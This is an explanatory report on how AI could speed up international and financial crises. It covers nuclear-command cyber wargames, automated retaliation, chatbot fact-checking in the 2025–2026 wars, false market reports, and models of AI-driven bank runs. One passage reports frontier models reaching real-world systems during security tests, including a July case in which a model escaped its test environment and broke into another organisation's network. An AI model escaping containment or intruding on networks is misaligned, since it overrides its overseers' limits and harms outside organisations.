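The most dangerous target would be the network a government uses to control its nuclear weapons. A leader who fears losing that control might feel pressure to fire first, by the same logic as Schelling's armed householder. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested this in wargames with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Each team played the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way into the enemy's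 nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a weakness the enemy might exploit.

Schneider and colleagues saw more danger in overconfidence than in fear of weakness. Teams that believed they could disable the enemy's nuclear command were more willing to attack its nuclear forces by other means, which could lead to inadvertent escalation if the enemy concluded that it was about to lose its weapons. Worry about their own weakness did not lead teams to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged some to give lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or to automate part of the process. Both steps make an accidental launch more likely.

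The games did not include AI attack tools, but the finding about overconfidence applies to such tools too. Suppose officials tell a president that their tool has broken into a test network in all 12 attempts. A tool that really worked only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing that perfect score. The real network would also differ from the test copy, and its defenders could change it the day before the attack. An attack that fails one time in five may be acceptable to a spy, but it would be far too unreliable for a plan to stop an enemy's missiles.

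### Automated response and hasty blame

Software that reacts to an intrusion can protect its own network, for instance by disconnecting a computer or locking an account, or it can strike back at the suspected attacker. The act-or-wait rule, which compares the harm from a mistaken action with the harm from delay, explains why protective actions are usually good candidates for automation. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $500 and leaving an intruder on it costs $50,000, the software should act whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 1%. Nobody needs to know who the intruder is, and staff can reconnect the laptop in the morning. Automatic disconnection is harder to justify for a hospital ward, a power station or a bank already under financial stress, where disconnecting a system could do more harm than the intruder.

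Retaliating against a cyberattack requires identifying the attacker correctly. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, told Wired that the agency was working on a system called MonsterMind that could detect a foreign cyberattack and strike back without human involvement. The agency did not confirm this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so an automatic response to an attack from China might hit a hospital in Russia. This problem is just as serious with faster software, which could also strike again before anyone noticed the first mistake.

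People make this error too, especially when they already expect trouble. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. The timing had made Iraq look guilty, but the weeks of investigation prevented a serious mistake.

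Attackers can also plant false clues. The malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained features copied from North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that one of the most convincing clues was forged, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. An AI tool that compares new malicious software with old samples might have pointed to North Korea in seconds. People who suspected a trick had to check whether the resemblance was genuine, and a leader who acted on the match before they finished would have accused the wrong country.

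Political pressure can also build before there is good evidence of an attack's purpose. Three days after the SolarWinds operation became public, Senator Dick Durbin called it "virtually a declaration of war" by Russia. Investigators later described it as espionage, which the United States also conducts, and the government responded with sanctions four months later. Better analysis could make early judgments like Durbin's more accurate. But it could also tempt leaders to respond while anger is highest, if it quickly identifies the attacker and they assume they also know the motive.

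Most people who faced an AI-directed operation in Whyte's election simulation hesitated, but officials who had bought a system that retaliates automatically would have no chance to hesitate before it acted.

### What 2025 and 2026 add

The number of AI-assisted attacks now seems to be growing. On 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, only faster and more cheaply. In its annual assessment, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed and scale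 of their activity.

More attacks can raise the overall risk even if each one is as unlikely to escalate as before. Suppose, to take an invented rate, that one serious attack in 2,000 leads to military retaliation. With 100 such attacks a year, the chance of at least one retaliation is about 5%. With 1,000, it is about 39%. The real increase should be smaller, because many of the new attacks are crimes that no government would answer with force. A government could also offset some of the increase by repairing flaws before attackers find them, and AI has made such repairs easier.

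Intrusions that nobody ordered are a newer problem. Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, describes a July case in which a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network. It also mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August. The victims of the two attacks might see much the same thing on their networks, although only the August attack is suspected to be the act of a state.

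This uncertainty could let a government that wants to avoid a fight accept an implausible claim that an AI agent acted alone. It could also help a government that ordered an attack deny it, which would make honest denials harder to believe. To support an honest denial, a company would have to find the agent's records and share them with a suspicious foreign government during the crisis. That might take too long, given that OpenAI took 83 days to send an email to a friendly government.

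## Can false information be checked before anyone acts on it?

Officials can often check a false claim before they act on it, but investors and social media users usually react before a correction reaches them. In April 2025 a false report about tariffs raised American share prices by nearly 6% in ten minutes. The television channel CNBC repeated the report and took about 20 minutes to correct it on air. AI tools now write many corrections faster than people do, but they are least reliable in the first hours of a crisis, before anyone has established the facts.

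A false claim can affect a crisis directly, by deceiving a leader, or indirectly, by deceiving the public or the markets so that a leader has to respond to their reaction. A leader who receives a doubtful report can usually wait while staff check it, but she cannot make investors wait before acting on a false one, even if she knows within seconds that it is false.

### How long do corrections take?

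Some of the best data on correction times come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's work. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues examined 1.8 million notes in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post, and only 11.5% of notes reached agreement on publication. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) gives a shorter average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. The longer average probably reflects a minority of notes that arrived many days late.

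Even a good note has little effect once most of the audience has seen the post. In one study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If views fell by the same proportion, a note that arrived after 80% of the audience had seen the post would prevent 46% of the remaining 20%, or about 9% of all views. A note that arrived after 40% had seen it would prevent about 28%.

X has let AI programs propose Community Notes since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86% since then. They work for SpaceXAI, which runs the system and built the largest AI writer. In June 2026 that program wrote 52% of the notes X displayed and was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers.

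People still decide which notes appear, and a note effectively needs ten ratings. More than half of the undecided notes had fewer than that. AI has therefore sped up writing notes more than rating them, much as faster analysis in a ministry does not make consultation faster.

Combining AI drafts with human suggestions has made the delay worse. X introduced such "collaborative notes" in February 2026, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they took longer to reach a verdict than notes by AI alone or people alone. Only 1.8% earned a helpful rating, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The suggestions generally improved the drafts, but the typical collaborative note attracted only 5 raters, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one. Most collaborative notes covered posts on which nobody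 else had proposed a note, so they may also have dealt with harder claims.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a three-month trial on X in which raters across the political spectrum preferred notes written by the researchers' AI to notes written by people. But the AI had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which is a large part of what needs checking in a modern war. The ratings also measure how helpful people found a note, which is not quite the same as whether it was true.

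### Chatbots in the first hours

Many people ask a chatbot instead of relying on the notes. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of almost 1.56 million English-language requests to two chatbots, Perplexity and X's Grok, between February and September 2025. Researchers compared Grok's verdicts on 188 posts with those of three professional fact-checkers. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers' verdicts matched each other's 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore agreed with a professional about as often as another professional did, at least on this mixture of posts.

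Grok did worse on a breaking story. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv drew 6.8 million views on X. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and received 312 replies. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that 31% of the replies confirmed the damage before a community note appeared under the video. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Even if each reply were independent, someone who asked three times and went with the majority would still have about a 23% chance of a false confirmation. Once the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to say that the video was not authentic, but it still got some answers wrong.

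Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested the effect of timing more systematically. From February 2026, its reporters asked several chatbots about claims just before publishing their own findings, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many questions they asked, so the error rate is unknown. Some chatbots corrected themselves by citing the new article. Others did not, and two versions of Google's Gemini kept describing a fake picture of the Earth as real. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and said the ordinary Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

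Chatbots do better on older falsehoods. In July 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, asked six chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the falsehoods and failed less often than ordinary search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Some of the falsehoods had been circulating since December, and NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each. The test therefore measured how well chatbots find an existing correction, which is easier than working out whether a new claim is true when a war has just begun.

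NewsGuard's regular audits show worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (NewsGuard, 2025) reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. The rate was more than 28% in January 2026, when NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on only ten claims. With so few claims, one unusually persuasive falsehood can change the result considerably. NewsGuard also sells data meant to protect AI models from false claims, so it benefits if developers worry about these rates.

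The opening days of the 2026 Iran war show how much chatbots depend on human checkers. Grok mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking group, three times on 27 February, 147 times the next day, when the bombing began, and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April it had mentioned the group 560 times, in 17 languages, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Grok brought the small team's work to people who would never have visited Factnameh's website. But Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes Grok giving inconsistent answers in Persian and English, and EBU's *AI on the frontlines* describes a case in which Grok insisted for hours that a genuine image was old and called media reports a hoax.

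An AI check can also be less independent than it looks. X's largest AI note writer uses versions of Grok to draft notes, and the Grok chatbot cites published notes as evidence. If human raters approved a mistaken draft, a user who then asked Grok would seem to get a second confirmation, although the note and Grok's answer might both come from the same error.

Detection software looks for traces of AI in a picture, so it can check an image before anyone has written about it. After the Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag, Google's SynthID detector showed that it had been made with Google's AI. SynthID looks for a hidden mark that only some AI tools add, so the absence of a mark does not prove a picture is genuine. Other detectors estimate the odds that a picture is fake, and they can wrongly flag many genuine ones. Suppose one war image in ten is fake,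 and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 10% of the real ones. In 1,000 images it would flag 90 fakes and 90 genuine pictures, so half of its flags would be wrong.

### Two false reports and the stock market

On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media shortly after the New York markets opened. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3% just after 10 a.m. and quickly recovered, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*. Gold and government bonds briefly rose, as they often do when investors are frightened. Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, writes that local authorities debunked the report within 20 minutes.

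The false tariff report of 7 April 2025 had a much larger effect. Share prices had been falling because of President Donald Trump's new tariffs. Kevin Hassett, his economic adviser, was asked on Fox News whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and replied only that the decision was up to the president. Accounts by GBH (2025), The Journal, PolitiFact and WCCB Charlotte's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* give this sequence:

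| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| Early morning | Hassett gives the interview |
| Nearly two hours later | Several X accounts post identical messages saying that Trump is considering a pause |
| 10:08 | The S&P 500 begins a rise of nearly 6% in about ten minutes |
| About 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
| About 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with over 850,000 followers, repeats the claim |
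| Soon afterwards | CNBC shows it in an on-screen graphic, and Reuters runs a story citing CNBC |
| Within about 20 minutes of CNBC's first report | CNBC corrects it on air |

The White House denied the report of a tariff pause, and Reuters withdrew its story. The rise had added $2.4 trillion to the market's value in about ten minutes. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) puts the full swing, up and down, at 8% in about half an hour. Prices were already rising when the Walter Bloomberg account posted the claim, so the account did not start the rally, but it probably helped spread the claim.

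Anyone could have checked the claim by replaying Hassett's answer. Traders had little incentive to, because someone who spent five minutes finding the clip would have missed half the rise. They may also have taken the reports on CNBC and then Reuters as two confirmations, although Reuters was relying on CNBC.

Corrections took roughly as long in both cases, yet the tariff report moved prices about twenty times as far. Investors already knew that people were urging Trump to pause the tariffs, which made the report more plausible, and a pause would have affected the profits of thousands of companies. Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, but this does not show that the false report influenced him, because he had many other reasons to worry about the markets by then.

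### Would customers move their deposits?

A false rumour about a bank could do more lasting damage than a false report about shares, because withdrawals can make a healthy bank fail. In February 2025 two British firms, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, published a study of whether AI-written rumours might start a run. They asked 500 UK residents how they would react to AI-generated news stories and posts suggesting that their money was unsafe. Tech Monitor reports that 60.8% said they were extremely likely (33.6%) or somewhat likely (27.2%) to move their money.

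The study measured stated intentions, and no one moved any money. Moving an account takes more effort than answering "somewhat likely" in a poll, and it gives the customer time to phone the bank or read a denial. People in a poll also look at what the researchers show them, but they might scroll past the same material on their phones.

The firms nevertheless projected that 1,000 advertisements could lead at least 405 people to act, and that £10 of advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. If each advertisement reached one person, the projection assumes that two-thirds of those who said they were likely to move their money would do so. If only 1% did, the number would be 6 instead of 405. The poll is a reason for banks to watch for rumours, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much money customers would move. It also cannot show how a rumour would affect customers in a real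 panic, when they may see their neighbours withdrawing money too.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, in response to a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir the month before. Missile strikes, drone attacks and air combat continued until a ceasefire a few days later. Viral fakes showed Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, admitting defeat and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, apologising, according to NewsMeter's *May 2025 OSINT Update* (2025). An AI-generated picture showed the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi, a Pakistani city, in ruins. Much of the other false material was old war footage with a new caption, which requires no AI.

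Some news organisations were fooled by false information or chose not to check it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) describes a surge of falsehoods in mainstream outlets in both countries, including reports of military victories that never happened. Viewers who distrusted social media could therefore have seen the same claims on television.

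The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2025) also asserts that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation". That is plausible, but the Center's evidence mainly concerns public opinion and diplomatic rhetoric, and does not link a particular strike to a particular falsehood. The timing also weakens the strongest version of the claim, because India chose its first strikes in response to a real attack, before the many false reports of battlefield victories. Falsehoods could still have made it harder for either government to stop, since people who believe their side is winning are less willing to accept a ceasefire.

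The Indian government did have to spend effort on the information war. Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war* reports that the government's fact-checking unit refuted more than 60 claims and that the government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts. The blocked material included news outlets, which shows how a government can use widespread falsehoods to justify wider censorship.

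### The 2026 Iran war

By 28 August 2026, NewsGuard had identified 151 false claims about the Iran war, which together had hundreds of millions of views. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* that most of the claims favoured Iran, though Iranian state media had originated only a handful. Over time, AI-generated images replaced miscaptioned footage, and people increasingly dismissed genuine material as AI-generated.

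After an American missile hit a school in Minab, Full Fact asked AI models about a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral, and Grok and one Gemini model labelled it real. Some opposition accounts outside Iran made the opposite error, claiming that a photograph of rows of small graves was AI-generated. Later checks confirmed that it was authentic. A general rule of doubting shocking pictures would have prevented the first error but encouraged the second.

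Too much doubt can also put people in danger. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how residents of Tehran struggled in June 2025 to tell whether Israeli evacuation warnings were real. Many distrusted both the Iranian and Israeli governments, the internet was down for long periods, and fake alerts circulated alongside official ones. Someone who waited for confirmation could have left too late.

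A rumour that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died shows how hard it can be to correct a false claim with genuine evidence. On 15 March he appeared in a video joking about the reports, and people then claimed the video was AI-generated. The same day, Iran's state news agency carried a vow by the Revolutionary Guard to kill him if he was still alive (Tuquero, 2026, *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*). The wording may have been mockery rather than uncertainty, but a government that believed an enemy leader was dead might misjudge who was giving the enemy's orders.

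### The Vahidi quotation

The clearest case of a falsehood reaching a leader began on the morning of 5 August 2026, when an X account in India posted a quotation attributed to Ahmad Vahidi, the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It said that Iran would keep pursuing nuclear weapons as long as the United States and Israel had them. There is no evidence that he said this. *From India to Israel to US*, by Stephen N R, traces the quotation's spread, drawing on a New York Times review. A second Indian account repeated it about two hours later. It then spread to popular Israeli accounts and to Israel's Channel 14. One of those accounts used the name of the Mossad intelligence agency but had no known link to it.

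Within hours, Netanyahu told an audience in Jerusalem that "we heard today" Vahidi declare that Iran intended to keep developing nuclear weapons. Republican Senator Rick Scott and the American ambassador to the United Nations shared the claim, and Fox News discussed it on air. The ambassador's post later disappeared, and Fox told viewers that the quotation was "unverified and inaccurate".

ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* reports that an extensive search found no speech, video, transcript or Iranian news report behind the quotation. Nobody needed AI to invent it or to check it. A Wall Street Journal reporter had asked on X whether anyone else was reporting it. Each new speaker who repeated the quotation made it look better supported without adding any evidence, so a chatbot that counted how many prominent people had repeated it could easily have judged it reliable.

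It is unclear whether Netanyahu was deceived by the quotation. His spokesman did not explain how it got into the speech, and in reply to ynet his office defended only the general claim that Iran wants nuclear weapons. He had argued this for years, so he may have believed the quotation, or he may have found it too useful to check. Neither account connects it to a military order. By August the war was in its sixth month, and Scott cited the quotation as proof that Trump's earlier decision to act had been right.

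### How much do leaders depend on public information?

Sceptics can point out that governments have their own intelligence. Posts in March 2026 claimed that Iranian missiles had struck the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, but the US Navy did not need a chatbot to find out whether its own ship had been hit. Millions of views also do not show that millions of people believed a claim, or that a minister did. In both wars, the known fakes mostly concerned battles that the two governments could observe directly.

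Claims about what an opponent intends are harder to check. A navy can inspect its own ship for damage, but officials have to infer a decision in Tehran from speeches, intercepted messages and leaks. An invented statement by a commander is therefore more dangerous than an invented picture of a burning ship. Leaders can also dismiss a real statement as fake. In April 2026 Trump said that an Iranian statement reported by CNN was "totally made up", and PolitiFact describes the dispute over what was authentic. Whoever is right in such a case, a negotiator needs to know which text the other government stands behind, and calling that government directly is a better way to find out than analysing the wording.

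Knowing that a report is false also protects a government less when the public is angry. In 2020 the political scientists Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo reported an experiment in which they asked members of Israel's parliament about a hypothetical crisis and randomly varied the description of public opinion. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political damage if they defied the public. The experiment did not involve fabricated videos, but it suggests that a falsehood could affect a decision by changing what voters want, even if the politicians know the truth.

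There is no documented case of a fake causing a military attack in either war, which is somewhat reassuring. But governments do not publish their deliberations, and a leader who had ordered a strike because of a forged video would have strong reason to hide it.

Faster AI checking helps officials most when it shows where a claim first appeared and whether the other reports all depend on that first appearance. NPR's experts recommend asking a chatbot to recheck the evidence and then reading the original sources. These checks take minutes, and the act-or-wait rule favours waiting for them whenever a delay would do little harm. Netanyahu would have lost almost nothing by leaving the quotation out of his speech until his staff had found the original.

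## What happens to a financial crisis when money moves in minutes?

When money can move in minutes, a financial crisis can do much of its damage before officials have met to discuss it. In May 2010 a wave of selling cut the price of the main futures contract on American shares by 5% in 13 minutes. In March 2023 customers withdrew a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in a day. Neither event involved today's AI. AI investors could make such crises faster, but experiments have produced conflicting results on when these investors would act together, and nobody has tested this in a live market.

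### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examines the trading records and quotes at length from the official report by two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a computer program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

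That rule could create a feedback loop, because traders who bought the contracts and quickly resold them added to the volume, which was the program's signal to sell faster. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls 5.1% |
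| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The futures are back near their earlier price |

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within milliseconds, did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price is about to fall, these firms can sell to the last buyers at the old price before slower traders can. Slower traders, including the market makers who normally stand ready to buy, protect themselves by holding less inventory. The researchers could not measure this cost directly because the CFTC ended academic access to the data after their first results appeared.

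CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the five-second pause with bringing buyers back. It has an interest in saying so, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses. One case cannot show how much the pause contributed, since buyers might have returned anyway once prices had fallen so far. The pause covered only the futures, and some individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover.

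Officials had no time to intervene in a 36-minute crisis, so the only timely intervention came from the exchange's software. Regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and a full explanation after 147, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their advisory committee made its recommendations the following February.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the investors who financed them. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* describes how the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of the bank's deposits had no government insurance, so most of its customers' money was at risk if it failed.

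On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Fortune (2023) reports that the bank ended that day with a cash balance of minus $958 million and told its supervisors that it expected customers to withdraw over $100 billion more on the 10th. California's regulator closed the bank that morning.

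The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* gives figures for earlier runs. The last column divides the share of deposits withdrawn by the number of business days:

| Bank | Run began | Insured deposits | Withdrawn | Business days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
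| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature Bank | March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 | 6% to 11% |

Online banking only partly explains the speed of bank runs. Continental Illinois lost deposits five times as fast as Washington Mutual did 24 years later, probably in part because far fewer of its depositors had insurance. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had the same reason to withdraw quickly, and they also knew each other. The Federal Reserve believes that social media and a close network of investors helped them withdraw together.

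The weekend was the authorities' most useful pause. The regulator closed the bank on a Friday, and on the Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly announced emergency measures, as MUFG (2023) notes. The agencies guaranteed all of the bank's deposits and offered other banks emergency loans. The failure still cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's review that beSpacific summarises. If customers could move large sums at any hour of any day, officials would lose much of the benefit of a weekend.

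### A model of running and staying

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada present a mathematical model of how AI could affect financial crises in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024). They assume that each investor can either run, by selling or withdrawing, or stay. A crisis follows if enough investors run.

| Symbol | Meaning |
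|---|---|
| θ | The strength of the financial system: the share of investors whose exit would cause a crisis |
| b | What an investor gains by staying if there is no crisis |
| c | The cost of staying, which the investor pays either way |
| μ | The share of investors that are AI systems |
| p | The chance that a human investor who tries to run gets out |
| θ* | The threshold: a system weaker than this fails |

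An investor who runs has a payoff of zero. One who stays gets b − c if the system survives and −c if it fails, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is above c/b. If b is 10 and c is 5, that chance must be above 50%.

Nobody knows θ exactly, but each investor has an estimate of it and runs if the estimate is too low. An investor who is exactly undecided cannot tell whether the others are more or less worried than she is, so she treats every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share who run is below θ is therefore θ. She is undecided when θ × b = c, so the threshold is c/b.

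Danielsson and Uthemann then consider AI investors, who may have more precise estimates. Greater precision makes a crisis sharper but no more likely, because the threshold does not depend on it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a system has a strength of 0.45, so it will fail. If investors' estimates can be wrong by up to 0.1, with every error in that range equally likely, 75% of them run. If the estimates can be wrong by only 0.01, all of them run. In a sound system with a strength of 0.55, 25% run needlessly in the first case and nobody does in the second.

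Shared information is more dangerous than private information. If AI investors rely on the same data and similar models, each can guess what the others have concluded. When the shared signal is precise enough compared with private ones, the strength of the financial system no longer determines whether a run happens. Given the same facts, investors may all stay or all run, depending on what they expect the others to do.

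The last change is speed. People who try to run succeed with probability p, while AI investors always succeed. The threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everyone tried. With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the results are:

| Share of AI investors (μ) | Share who would get out | Threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.30 |
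| Half | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.50 |

A system with a strength of 0.35 would survive if all its investors were people and fail if half were AI. If every strength between 0 and 1 were equally likely, replacing all the people with AI would raise the chance of a crisis from 30% to 50%.

But 0.50 is also the threshold in the simpler version of the model, where anyone who wants to leave can. AI speed raises the risk only by removing delays that kept people's money in place, and phones and online banking have already removed many of those delays. If people could get out 95% of the time, the threshold without AI would be 0.475, and AI could raise it by only 0.025. The formula therefore implies that faster AI matters most in markets where people are still slow to leave, and less for a bank like Silicon Valley Bank.

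The model also treats speed only as a better chance of getting out, so it cannot show whether a crisis would take a week or an hour. Danielsson and Uthemann do expect crises to unfold in minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they once took, but they argue this separately, drawing partly on events like the flash crash. They also expect AI to make ordinary days calmer by absorbing small shocks, but to make rare crises worse.

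### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Danielsson and Uthemann treat AI as a rational investor that maximises its gains. Hansen and Lee (2026), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, tested how language models actually trade. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated a 2009 experiment on 32 financial professionals, with four language models in place of the professionals.

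Each trader could buy or sell an asset whose price started at 50. If there had been news, the asset's true value was either 0 or 100, and each informed trader received a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Traders also saw what others had bought and sold. Hansen and Lee defined herding as ignoring one's own hint to follow the market.

In one version, everyone knew that there had been news, and the price fully reflected earlier trades, so it always paid to follow the hint. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In a second version, news was uncertain and the price adjusted too slowly, so following the crowd was sometimes profitable. Hansen and Lee also ran this version with extra instructions on how to maximise profit:

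| | Professionals | AI | AI guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |

Without guidance, the models ignored earlier trades even when they should have learned from them. In one case, four of the six previous traders had bought, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the hint, and calculated that the asset was worth 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. The correct values, given the earlier trades, were 96 and 83, so it should have bought either way.

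Hansen and Lee suggest that AI traders could make bubbles less likely, but that holds only if firms don't change how the models trade by default. In the second version of the experiment, guidance raised the average payoff from about 4 to 15, so an investment firm would have good reason to guide its models too. The four models tested are also old, and newer ones might use past trades without guidance, which might make them herd more.

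The experiment does not test the danger of shared information, because each trader's hint was separate. Suppose 100 traders each have separate information that is right 70% of the time. About 30 will take the wrong side, so sellers can find buyers. If all 100 rely on the same report, they will all want to sell at once, even without copying each other, and 30% of the time they will all be wrong. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, describes one study in which similar prompts led models to trade alike and another in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers had shown them.

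When Hansen and Lee marked good news in green and bad news in red, the models followed their hints almost every time. When the colours were swapped, the models followed them only 51% of the time, and in 25% of decisions they bought on bad news and sold on good. Danielsson and Uthemann worry about a similar weakness on a larger scale in a crisis. They worry that banks learn to trust AI in ordinary times, when conditions resemble its training data, and then depend on it in a crisis, when conditions are different.

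### AI depositors and bank runs

In a bank run, AI systems can act together without copying each other or sharing data, because each has a reason to protect its own money. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with language models as its fifteen depositors. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software used that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdrew. The bank paid withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, and it could survive if enough depositors stayed.

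Seven models each played five games, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 (77%). In a similar game, a company's lenders could renew their loans or demand repayment. The company defaulted in 29 of 35 games, usually before its first assets had matured.

Hansen and Lee's traders largely ignored what others did, while these depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Acting early matters more in the depositors' game, because a depositor who withdraws late may get nothing, whereas a trader who sells late gets a worse price.

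Fu and colleagues also let players promise to stay, and the software enforced the promises:

| Arrangement | Bank survived | Company paid its debts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 35 games | 6 of 35 games |
| The bank or company pays those who promise to stay | 19 | 18 |
| It asks for promises without paying | 25 | 22 |
| Depositors or lenders form their own group | 26 | 20 |

Paying for promises worked least well, perhaps because the payments added to the bank's own debts, so it made few offers. Timing seemed to matter more than money. When players committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of games ended well, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early promises may have reassured the other players, but players may also have been more willing to make promises in games that were already going well.

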